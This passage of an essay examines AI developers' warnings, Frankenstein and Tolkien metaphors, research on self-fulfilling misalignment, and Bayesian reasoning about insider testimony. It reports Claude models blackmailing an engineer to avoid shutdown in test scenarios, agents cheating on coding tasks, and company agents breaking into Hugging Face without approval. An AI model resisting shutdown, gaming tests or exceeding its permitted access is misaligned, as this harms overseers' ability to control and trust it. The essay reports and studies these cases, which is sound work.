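Amodei's January essay opens with a scene from the film *Contact* in which a panel asks an astronomer what one question she would ask an alien civilisation. She would ask how it survived its "technological adolescence" without destroying itself. Adolescence is a stage everyone goes through, through no fault of their own. Amodei calls the coming passage "inevitable" and writes that humanity "is about to be handed" enormous power, without mentioning at that point that his own company is among those handing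 it over. The comparison is also reassuring, because most adolescents become adults. But only aliens that had survived could answer the astronomer's question, so their answer would not show how many other civilisations had failed.

The same essay criticises some of the loudest warnings of 2023 and 2024 for language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", a complaint that SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) reports near the top. Yet Amodei used "I'm sorry, Dave" as the heading for his discussion of AI systems with hostile aims. The murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* says this when it refuses an order. The heading is less inconsistent with his criticism than it looks, because he also objected that the people giving those warnings demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, and quoting a film is not such a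 demand. But only the lack of evidence is a reason to discount a warning, since a warning can sound like science fiction and still be correct. In 2023, that would have been true of a warning that a company's agents would break out of a test and attack another company.

Amodei's June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* opens with Treebeard, a walking, talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who is so slow that he takes a day to greet another tree. Two Hobbits try to rouse him before an army cuts down his forest. Treebeard stands for governments, and the Hobbits for people who see how fast AI is moving. The essay ends with Treebeard and his forest "waking up".

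*When Power Writes the Rules*, from a newsletter that describes itself as a human-AI hybrid, points out that the army belongs to Saruman, a wizard and former ally who came to believe that the emergency justified his own accumulation of power. The newsletter argues that the companies closest to the technology would supply much of the expertise for the rules Amodei proposes, and so would gain influence from them, though it does not accuse him of bad motives. The parallel has some force, because Anthropic's leaders justify building dangerous systems partly by their distrust of everyone else who might build them. It is limited, however, because Saruman hid his plans, while Amodei publishes his and asks governments to restrain him.

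The innocent explanation for both openings is that writers choose familiar stories that suit their point. Amodei needed an image of slow institutions, which a story about a guilty inventor would not have given him. Elsewhere in the June essay, he does discuss the makers of AI. He compares AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, whose manufacturers answer to regulators, and proposes compulsory outside testing and a government power to block a model's release. He adds that the most powerful systems may one day look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" and need stricter rules. These proposals are much better evidence than the stories of how he sees his own responsibility.

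Elon Musk said that AI was "summoning the devil", in Scientific American's wording, an image that makes the developer the culprit. The magazine likens his plan to settle Mars, partly as a refuge if AI goes rogue, to Victor's flight from the creature. Musk still helped to found OpenAI and later started xAI, so developers who describe their work this way do not necessarily hold back from it.

Sam Altman also took his story from Tolkien. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, but it bounced off and hurt no one. The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* reports that he responded with a blog post admitting past mistakes and comparing the industry's power struggles to the ring of power, which corrupts most of those who touch it. He wrote that the pursuit of AGI, or artificial general intelligence, "makes people do crazy things". PC Gamer's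 *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* explains that he meant the contest over who controls AGI, not the technology itself.

The ring comparison, unlike the Treebeard one, makes the developers' own ambition part of the danger, but it also partly excuses them, because in Tolkien's book the ring does the corrupting. Tolkien's heroes decide that nobody can safely own it, themselves included, and a developer who took that seriously would welcome outside control of his company. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* objected that OpenAI was instead using its resources to fight democratic oversight. Five months later, Altman told the Security Council that companies could not regulate themselves, which is closer to the heroes' view.

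## What these stories do to public opinion and to AI models

Altman and Amodei chose stories that suited their arguments, as their critics do. Researchers have tested whether such stories change people's minds, but mostly with metaphors other than Frankenstein. In 2026 they also tested whether stories about AI affect AI models, because the models' training text contains many such stories.

### What people compare AI to

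Few Americans seem to think of a monster when they choose their own comparison for AI. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people a month, in samples that matched the US population, for twelve of the months between May 2023 and August 2024. Each person completed the sentence "AI is like...". After discarding answers that looked machine-written, the researchers had 11,790 metaphors and sorted about nine-tenths of them into 20 groups.

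The largest groups compared AI to a tool (10 per cent), a brain (10 per cent) and a search engine (9 per cent). No group was about Frankenstein or monsters. Only the "thief" group, with 57 people (0.5 per cent), had metaphors that were cold on average. Wiener's genie accounted for 4 per cent, but most of the people who chose it were thinking of its powers, not of wishes that go wrong. Other groups also contain some threatening comparisons, so the study doesn't give an exact share for them. The robot group (8 per cent) includes the Terminator, and one person in the animal group (2 per cent) wrote of a tame wolf that could be dangerous. The question was also about the best metaphor for how AI works, which probably led people to describe a mechanism more often than a fear.

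Over the period, the share of metaphors that made AI human-like rose by 34 per cent and their average warmth by 41 per cent. People increasingly compared AI to teachers, friends and assistants, and less often to computers and search engines. The data end two years before the developers' warnings of autumn 2026, so the public's comparisons may have changed since.

People who called AI a thief trusted it less, and those who called it a god or a brain trusted it more. But the metaphors explained little of the variation in trust. Differences in age, sex, race, date and use of AI accounted for 12 per cent of it, the 20 groups of metaphors added only 3 percentage points, and the metaphors' warmth, competence and human-likeness added another 6. Cheng and colleagues caution that their data cannot establish causes. Thinking of AI as a thief may make people distrust it, or they may call it a thief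 because they already distrust it.

An older British survey found much more anxiety. For *Scary Robots* (2019), Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal showed just over 1,000 people eight common narratives about AI, four hopeful and four fearful. Only two, in which AI makes life easier or longer, aroused more excitement than concern. The survey predates ChatGPT, but its method probably also explains part of the difference. People shown a story about a robot uprising and asked how they feel will report more worry than people who can choose any comparison.

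Psychologists have named a scale after the novel, but it covers only attitudes to humanoid robots. Nomura, Sugimoto and colleagues (2012), in *Social acceptance of humanoid robots in Japan*, developed the Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire to measure how far people accept these robots, and what they hope and fear from them. The HRI Scale Database's entry, *Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire (FSQ)* (2024), quotes the idea behind the scale, which is that Western cultures supposedly treat creation as taboo and suspect new technology in itself, while Japan may judge each invention on its merits. This idea is closer to the reading of the novel as a story about overreach than to Asimov's Frankenstein complex, which is about robots turning on their makers.

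The evidence for that cultural contrast is mixed. *Differences on social acceptance of humanoid robots between Japan and the UK*, an online survey by Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn, found that British people felt more negative about humanoid robots than Japanese people did. Another comparison found the British less negative overall, though they did not want robots to do work that required empathy or independent decisions. Neither result shows that Shelley's story caused anyone's attitude, and a scale about humanoid robots may not apply to software without a body.

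### Whether a metaphor changes a judgement

To measure a metaphor's effect, researchers have to randomly assign people to read different metaphors. The best-known experiments of this kind are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that crime was a virus infecting the city, with the same crime figures in both versions. Readers of the beast version were more likely to propose catching and jailing criminals, while readers of the virus version were more likely to propose tackling poverty and improving schools. When the researchers asked what had influenced them, the students cited the figures and not the metaphor.

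In follow-up experiments online, the single word "beast" or "virus" was enough to produce the effect. The word had no effect when people saw it beforehand in a vocabulary exercise, which suggests that the comparison mattered and not just the word. In a version where people chose which aspect of the problem to investigate, the metaphor influenced their choice when it appeared in the first sentence of the report but not in the last. People apparently used it to interpret what they read next.

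*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) found no such effect in four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States. The researchers added a neutral version in which crime was simply a "problem". They also tested a text that left out phrases that might have reinforced either metaphor, such as "defense systems have weakened". Reading about crime made people keener on enforcement whichever version they saw. The first three experiments were too small to detect a small effect reliably, but the fourth was large enough.

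Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), where they blamed the missing effect on neighbourhood watch, one of the five policies that people could choose. On a scale from 0 for pure reform to 100 for pure enforcement, people had rated it 59 in the earlier research but only 37 in 2014. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform, the metaphor effect reappeared in the fourth experiment by Steen and colleagues. That is a weak defence by itself, because researchers who reclassify answers in published data can often find a classification that suits them. Their new experiment with 521 people is more convincing. It left out the disputed option and offered only street patrols or school reform, and the effect appeared again.

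A metaphor can probably shift opinion on a policy, but only slightly and not in every setting. In the earlier five-option experiments, the effect sizes were 0.15 and 0.17 on a measure where researchers conventionally call 0.1 small and 0.3 medium.

None of these experiments used Frankenstein. Going by the crime results, readers who think of AI as a monster might want to cage it, but those who remember that Shelley's monster is also a neglected child might prefer better care. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human-like, concludes that researchers still need to investigate what role such framing plays in causing public fears. Researchers could test the Frankenstein comparison directly and cheaply by giving people the same account of the Hugging Face attack, with and without Victor in it, and asking what governments should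 do.

### Extinction warnings and present harms

Better evidence exists on the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three experiments they ran in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news items about AI catastrophes, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, while a control group read nothing.

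The catastrophe stories raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people thought more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a possible sign that the stories distracted them from those harms. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and the third and largest experiment found no such drop.

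This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry and that fear of extinction uses it up. It is less relevant to Shoker and Garzón's complaint, which is about public debate and political priorities. Parliamentary committees can hold only a limited number of hearings, even if people can worry about two things at once. The 2026 review of anthropomorphism similarly notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The experiments also measured answers given just after people read a few headlines, which may not match the effect of months of coverage.

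Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction messages have not produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They also argue that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, campaigners who stress extinction may be boring or repelling the public more than distracting it.

There is little evidence on how warnings from AI company leaders in particular affect public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of the headlines but not the speaker. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March. This could show whether opinions changed during the evening, but the audience had chosen to come, and no comparison group heard the same case from someone else. A chief executive's warning might be more persuasive because he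 knows the technology, or less persuasive because he sells it. Testing this would require an experiment that attributes the same words to different speakers.

### How a rebellious machine gets into a model

Stories could affect AI systems more directly. Pretraining text includes novels, film summaries, news reports and safety research in which AI systems deceive people or resist being switched off. To predict such text well, a model has to capture how AI characters usually behave. Developers later train it to answer as an AI assistant. If it has few examples of how an assistant should act in an unusual situation, it may behave like the AI systems in the pretraining text. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

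Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four versions of a small language model from scratch. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they used a list of blocked terms to filter out about 9 per cent of the documents, which removed most discussion of AI and of hostile non-human characters such as HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The other two learned from ordinary text plus artificial documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. In one model's documents the AI systems behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well. The artificial documents included research papers, news articles, science fiction and film plots.

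The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible courses of action. In one scenario, an AI system is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to the system's own. The artificial documents had described situations similar to those in about two-thirds of the scenarios. The researchers left the rest out of the documents to see whether any effect would spread to them.

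| Training text | Harmful choices, scenarios like those in the documents | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 45 to 31 per cent is the best evidence that what people write about AI makes models worse. It cannot show that fiction is the cause, because the filter also removed news and safety research. Adding documents about bad AI had a fairly small effect, and only on scenarios like those in the documents. Adding documents about good AI had a much larger effect, which extended to scenarios the documents had not covered.

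The benefit also survived further training, in which the models learned from sample conversations and from preferences between pairs of answers. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI made the harmful choice 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the ordinary model. But the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI also ended up better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. Some versions that received these documents later in pretraining stayed worse than the ordinary model.

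These models were far weaker than current ones and answered only multiple-choice questions, so a bad score meant that they had predicted bad answers, not that they had taken harmful actions. They also weren't trained with the reinforcement learning that developers now rely on.

### Whether the effect reaches stronger models

OpenAI tried the same documents on a larger model and included that later stage. Its paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's earlier reasoning models. One version was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and the third on neither. All three then learned mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, partly by reinforcement learning.

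On the multiple-choice scenarios, the three versions still ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. When they acted as agents, with chances to break rules secretly or cheat on impossible coding problems, their average scores did not differ significantly. In ordinary conversation, the version trained on good documents and the version trained on bad ones both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that any text about alignment, whether the AI in it behaves well or badly, may make the subject more prominent to the model. It calls the results preliminary.

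Anthropic reached a more favourable conclusion about stories two months later. In fictional test scenarios, its Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that safety training had covered chat but hardly any situations in which the model used tools and acted alone. They think that in those situations the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it. One clue was that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name. They wrote that the model had "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction.

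They then trained models on new stories about admirable AI systems, together with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. With a large enough set, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement from this kind of training lasted through reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's results conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which would reinforce the stories. OpenAI's rewarded correct mathematics and code and included no safety training. Anthropic's documents also explained a character's values and reasons at length. Good stories may need support from later training.

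Neither team removed science fiction from the training text to see whether the bad behaviour went away. Adding good stories helped Claude, but this doesn't prove that science fiction caused the misbehaviour. Conversations in which Claude advised users on their own ethical dilemmas reduced it to about zero, even though they contained no stories about AI.

Anthropic was less cautious in public. It wrote on X that the source of Claude's blackmail behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude's 'Blackmail' Behavior to Online AI Narratives*. Futurism's *Blame Game* accused the company of blaming humanity for its own product. The accusation is fair, because Anthropic chose the training text. Its post also blamed the factor it controlled least, while its own researchers held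 gaps in its safety training largely responsible.

### Text against direct training

Other experiments suggest that text alone is a weak influence when later training contradicts it. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) used an invented world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about clerks who follow a fair-minded charter even when it costs more, then on 8,192 worked examples in which following the charter was also the cheapest option. When the charter later conflicted with the cheapest option, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

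The researchers then repeated the process but changed 164 of the examples (2 per cent) so that the clerk chose profit over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, though in conversation it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. The experiments did not involve rebellious machines, and most were run only once. But if the result carries over, a few rewarded acts of cheating could affect a model more than many stories about honest AI, and the reverse might be true of a few good examples and many bad stories.

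In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a similar gap between talk and conduct when they trained a model on documents that presented cheating on tests as acceptable. They hoped to prevent the problem Amodei described, in which a model that learns to cheat starts misbehaving in other ways. The model spoke more favourably of cheating but still became broadly misaligned after it learned to cheat. Telling the model, during the training that taught it to cheat, that cheating was acceptable prevented this. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that an earlier Anthropic experiment had succeeded with documents, so the method may depend on details that nobody has yet identified. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can give a model new associations but do not easily override old ones.

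Future models may train on developers' warnings, which are themselves text about dangerous AI. But these experiments are a poor reason to stop giving warnings. Removing discussion of AI helped much less than adding good examples, and many of the good examples described an AI system that considered a harmful act and decided against it. Developers can also publish a warning and leave it out of their training data.

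### A creature that people expected to be a monster

Self-fulfilling misalignment sounds like Shelley's plot, in which people produce a monster by expecting one. The charter experiment also has a parallel in the novel, where a beating and a gunshot undo what the creature learned from months of watching the De Laceys.

The similarity does not extend to the cause of the harm. A model can learn a bad pattern from text without anyone mistreating it. People wrote most of that text before the model existed, and treating the finished model kindly would not remove the pattern.

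## How much a maker's warning should change a belief

Victor Frankenstein's first fear of his creature was not evidence that it was dangerous, because he would have felt the same fear even if it had been gentle. A developer's fear is evidence that AI is dangerous only if the developer would be less likely to express it about safe AI.

The likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of evidence should change a belief in a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The American philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, applies the ratio to testimony. He asks how people who cannot judge a subject for themselves can decide which experts to trust, and he treats an expert's belief as evidence. If the expert would hold the belief whether or not it was true, the ratio is 1 and listeners learn nothing about the claim from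 the belief.

To use the ratio, a listener takes the odds she gave the claim beforehand and multiplies:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 5 per cent, for example, is odds of 1 to 19.

### Which danger

The calculation requires a definite claim, and "AI is dangerous" is too vague. If it means only that AI agents sometimes escape their operators' control, everybody already knows it is true. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone's approval, so nobody has to rely on a developer's warning to believe it. A stronger claim is that a serious loss-of-control incident will happen, for example one in which an AI system kills thousands of people before its operators can stop it. A developer who has watched models evade restrictions in tests knows something relevant to that claim.

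Human extinction requires much more. A system would have to be capable of killing everyone, act in a way that led to that, and defeat all the people trying to prevent it. Tests that catch a model cheating are relevant to the first steps but provide very little evidence about the last ones. Suppose one serious incident in a hundred would end in extinction. Testimony that raised the probability of an incident from 5 to 24 per cent would then raise the probability of extinction from 0.05 to 0.24 per cent, unless the speaker also had evidence about the later steps. Coxon and Hubinger both spoke of AI killing everyone, but most of what a researcher can observe at work concerns whether people can control the systems.

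### A worked example

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of a serious loss-of-control incident within ten years, and a company then publishes an essay warning about the danger. Companies publish such essays for many reasons, so this example uses invented probabilities of 0.9 that the essay would appear if the incident is going to happen and 0.6 if it is not. The ratio of those probabilities is 1.5, so the reader should raise the estimate from 5 per cent to about 7.

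Now suppose the reader had instead picked one researcher in advance, and she resigns in alarm. Suppose the probability of this is 0.30 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false. The ratio is 6, which raises the reader's probability for the claim from 5 per cent to about 24 per cent. The essay is three times as likely as the resignation if the claim is true, but it is much weaker evidence because it is also likely if the claim is false.

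| What happens | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if the claim is false | Ratio | 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company publishes the essay | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 7.3% |
| The company publishes no essay | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.3% |
| The named researcher resigns in alarm | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 24% |
| The named researcher does not resign in alarm | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 3.7% |

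A reader's initial belief matters as much as the ratio. After the same resignation, a reader who began at 50 per cent should reach 86 per cent, while one who began at 0.1 per cent should reach only 0.6 per cent. Two readers can therefore agree on how strong a warning is as evidence and still disagree about AI after hearing it.

The table also shows that silence is evidence. If a warning raises the probability of danger, the absence of the warning has to lower it. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*, an economics paper, states the general rule that nobody can expect new information to move her beliefs in a particular direction. In the example, the reader thinks there is a 61.5 per cent chance that the essay will appear. Her estimate of the danger will be 7.3 per cent if it does and 1.3 per cent if it doesn't, and the average of the two, weighted by how likely each outcome is, is the 5 per cent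 she started with. Someone who would take a company's alarm as proof of danger and its silence as proof of a cover-up breaks this rule. So does a sceptic who lowers his estimate when companies sound the alarm, because he thinks it is marketing, and would also lower it if they said nothing.

Because the reader expected the essay, its absence would change her mind more than its publication. How much real silence should change her mind depends on whether people are free to speak. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that AI companies began restricting what their staff could publish around 2022. One former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for unflattering implications. Another former OpenAI researcher said that claims about how good AI would be faced "a much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides. Under such restrictions,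 silence is common whether or not there is danger, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. A warning that such a company allows its staff to publish is therefore more informative.

### A colleague who agrees

Suppose a colleague of the named researcher, who has seen the same test results, announces that she is right. Multiplying the odds by 6 again would be correct only if the colleague had reached his view independently. It would take the reader from 24 per cent to about 65.

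Goldman illustrates the mistake with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but even a thousand followers agreeing with him adds no evidence beyond his own word. The same is true of a follower who agrees with the guru only 80 or 40 per cent of the time, if he is just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A second person's agreement adds evidence only if that person is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false.

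If the colleague would back the researcher with probability 0.6 when the claim is true and 0.5 when it is false, his support would have a ratio of 1.2 and would move the reader from 24 per cent to about 27. Goldman describes two ways a second witness can add more than that. He may have evidence of his own, such as a separate experiment, or he may have tested the first witness's reasons against objections she had not considered.

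Hubinger's quick reply to Coxon was only partly independent evidence, since the two men worked at the same company. But his admission that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence came from his own work, so it should count as new evidence. The July letter is harder to weigh, because its 1,171 signatories endorsed a text somebody else had written and many of them work together. Their agreement is stronger evidence than one person's opinion but much weaker than 1,171 independent opinions.

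### One resignation among thousands

The ratio of 6 applies only because the reader chose the researcher before anything happened. The public mostly heard of Coxon because he had resigned, so the calculation is different for them.

Suppose frontier developers employ 5,000 people, and each has a 0.001 probability of resigning in alarm in a given year even if AI is safe. They might be anxious, have misread a result or have fallen out with their managers. The probability that nobody resigns in alarm that year is 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or about 0.7 per cent, so at least one alarmed resignation is more than 99 per cent likely. It can't be much likelier if AI is dangerous, so knowing only that somebody has resigned in alarm is almost worthless as evidence of danger.

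The number of resignations is more useful. If real danger would double each employee's probability to 0.002, readers should expect about ten alarmed resignations a year instead of five. Ten resignations would give a ratio of about 7, slightly stronger evidence than the named researcher's resignation. Five would give a ratio of about 0.2 and should make the reader less worried than before. This assumes that employees decide independently, but one famous resignation can easily prompt others.

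The National's *AI could kill us all* (2026), a Bloomberg report, called Coxon's thread the latest in a series of increasingly dire warnings from inside the industry. To learn much from these warnings, readers would need to know how many people the companies employed at the time of each one, since a fast-growing company will have more departures of every kind. They would also need to allow for selective reporting, because reporters write about researchers who leave in fear but not those who leave for a better salary or stay because they think everything is going well.

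The person's statement on leaving can be much better evidence than the departure itself. Even if the systems were safe, many people who left might write that they were frightened. Far fewer would write that managers had gone ahead despite a particular failed test, because colleagues could contradict them. Coxon's statement falls between these two kinds, since he reported his colleagues' fears as well as his own.

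### Talk and sacrifice

An essay or an interview is what economists call cheap talk, because the speaker gives up nothing just by saying the words. Cheap talk can still be informative. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a firm that can offer Sally a demanding job or an easy one but does not know how able she is. If an able Sally would prefer the demanding job and a less able Sally the easy one, she will tell the truth, because a lie would get her the job she likes less. If the demanding job pays so well that she wants it either way, she will always claim to be able, and the firm should ignore her claim.

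Most speakers want some, but not all, of the same things as their listeners. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models what an informed speaker can convey in that case. The speaker reports only a range that contains the truth, and conveys more when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

Suppose that a danger could be anywhere from 0 to 10, with every level equally likely beforehand, and that an expert always wants the public to think it is 1 point worse than it is. If she gives exact figures, the public will subtract 1, so she will add another, and soon nobody can rely on the figures. But she can honestly use two words, "minor" for anything below 3 and "serious" for anything above. The public will take "minor" to mean about 1.5 and "serious" about 6.5, the middle of each range. When the true level is 2, she would like people to believe 3. "Minor" brings them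 closer to 3 than "serious" does, so she has no reason to lie. If she wanted to exaggerate by 2.5 points or more, she would call so many minor dangers serious that the public would learn nothing from the word. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, talk conveys no information when the two sides' interests are completely opposed.

AI developers want to stay alive as much as everyone else does, so their warnings are meaningful. But their interests differ from the public's over money and regulation, so the rough size of the danger they describe is more trustworthy than any figure they give. Hubinger's "above 10 per cent" is more useful as a statement that the risk is too high to ignore than as a measurement.

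Giving up a good job is a costly signal, an act that an insincere person would find too expensive to fake. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed that a signal must also cost more for people who lack the quality it is meant to show. In his example, employers cannot tell which applicants are productive, so they pay 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else. Education costs unproductive people twice as much as productive ones, counting effort and unpleasantness as well as money. Suppose the required amount costs a productive applicant 0.75 and an unproductive one 1.5. The productive applicant gets the education because it leaves them with 1.25, more than the 1 they would earn without it. The unproductive applicant would be left with only 0.5, so they go without. If education cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing.

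Resigning is probably easier for a sincere person than for an insincere one, because the sincere person also escapes work she thinks is wrong. Resignation is therefore fairly good evidence of sincerity. But a sincere person gives up as much by resigning over a mistaken fear as over a correct one, so most of the named researcher's ratio of 6 has to come from her knowledge and judgement. Coxon, who by Stanciuc's account was leaving the industry, gave up more than Leike, who moved to another frontier developer. That is a reason to be more confident that Coxon meant what he wrote, but it isn't a reason to prefer his forecast to Leike's.

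### What a builder can know

A warning is most useful when the speaker has seen something that listeners cannot. Developers can study models that their companies have not released, watch them during training and read unpublished test results. A developer who only repeats arguments from published books has no advantage over anyone else who has read them.

Building a model is also a different skill from predicting its effects on the world. Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends partly on how governments, armies and rival companies respond, and machine-learning researchers have no special training in those subjects. Outsiders often rely on credentials, which Goldman treats as a form of agreement because they show that other experts think well of someone. But Hinton and LeCun share a Turing Award and disagree about the risk of extinction from AI, so outsiders can't use the award to decide which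 of them is right.

Goldman also separates knowing the answers in a field from knowing the evidence and what the leading researchers make of it. Someone can read every argument about superintelligence and still be wrong about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, to test whether they knew the arguments. It found that 63 per cent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final aims. The experts who worried least knew the fewest safety concepts, while the most worried knew slightly less about machine learning.

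That result weakens the testimony of relaxed experts who have never looked at the question. It supports the worried experts less than it seems to, because learning the arguments may make people worry, but people who already worry may also be more likely to learn them.

### Fear that came before the job

Any count of frightened safety researchers has the same problem. On a five-point scale of agreement with the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, the safety researchers Field surveyed averaged 1.57, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. They disagreed even more strongly with the statement that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. The exact averages mean little, because only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, fewer than one respondent in ten was a safety researcher, and most of those came from a single fellowship. But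 the direction is unsurprising, since people who think a danger is imaginary rarely devote their careers to preventing it.

If most safety researchers were frightened before they took the job, their fear would be just as common even if the job had taught them nothing alarming. A change of mind late in a career, like Hinton's, is better evidence. Alarm is also more surprising from people who build the models than from people hired to study their risks, because anyone who thinks the technology is too dangerous to build has a reason not to apply for a job building it. Coxon had worked on pretraining, so his fear is somewhat more informative than the same fear from someone on a safety team.

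Researchers also influence one another's opinions. Transformer describes a small community around London and the San Francisco Bay Area whose members train on the same programmes, share friends and sometimes homes, and often depend on the same donors. One donor, Coefficient Giving, has spent more than $205 million on work related to advanced AI since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces how the community develops and spreads its ideas through careers advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Its members work in companies, universities and policy organisations, according to the notice for a talk by the researcher Shazeda Ahmed at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre. A company researcher, a professor and a government adviser who all warn about AI may therefore seem to have reached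 their views independently when they formed them in the same community.

Goldman thinks a bias that runs through a whole field is harder for outsiders to detect than one person's financial interest. Financial bias can show up when studies with different funders are compared. He cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of research on cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. A field-wide bias leaves no such comparison group, because the people who could confirm a finding share the bias. Research on AI scheming runs this risk, according to a paper quoted by Transformer, because concerned researchers may read too much into a model's odd behaviour, as researchers who studied language in apes did fifty years ago.

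These ties don't make the community wrong. Researchers who are friends can still run separate experiments, and sharing a donor doesn't change how often a model cheats on a test. Shared culture matters most when researchers have to rely on judgement, such as when they estimate the odds of extinction, and least when they are counting results.

### Reasons that others can check

Someone who cannot follow a technical argument can still learn from watching experts argue. If one expert answers every objection her opponent raises and the opponent does not answer hers, Goldman takes this as a sign, though not proof, that she knows more. He trusts speed and polish less, because a good debater can acquire them without knowing the subject. By this test, Anthropic's official response to Coxon was not reassuring, because it left the alignment problem unanswered.

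Goldman thinks a record of past success may be the best guide to whether to trust an expert. Outsiders can use it because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe in April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. How earlier makers' warnings turned out is therefore relevant to the warning from AI developers. A correct prediction of extinction could not improve a forecaster's record, because nobody would be left to check it. Developers who want a record that the public can judge have to make smaller, dated predictions about what models will do before then.

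Publishing the evidence is better still. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with information that listeners can verify, which a speaker can withhold but cannot fake. A company with reassuring test results has good reason to release them, so if it publishes nothing, outsiders who know it ran the tests can reasonably suspect that the results were bad. Amodei's proposal to embed outside evaluators would make this inference easier, because the evaluators would know which tests exist.

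Once outsiders can examine the evidence behind a developer's fear, they should not count the fear as further evidence. A reader who raises her estimate of the risk because of the attack on Hugging Face, and raises it again because the attack alarmed Amodei, has counted the same event twice, unless Amodei knows something about the attack that she does not.

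## What developers gain and lose by sounding the alarm

Developers have not published much of what they know, so outsiders also have to ask whether a company would have issued a warning even without good grounds, because the warning benefits it. Critics have suggested several possible benefits, and they disagree about whether the people giving the warnings believe what they say.

### Danger as an advertisement

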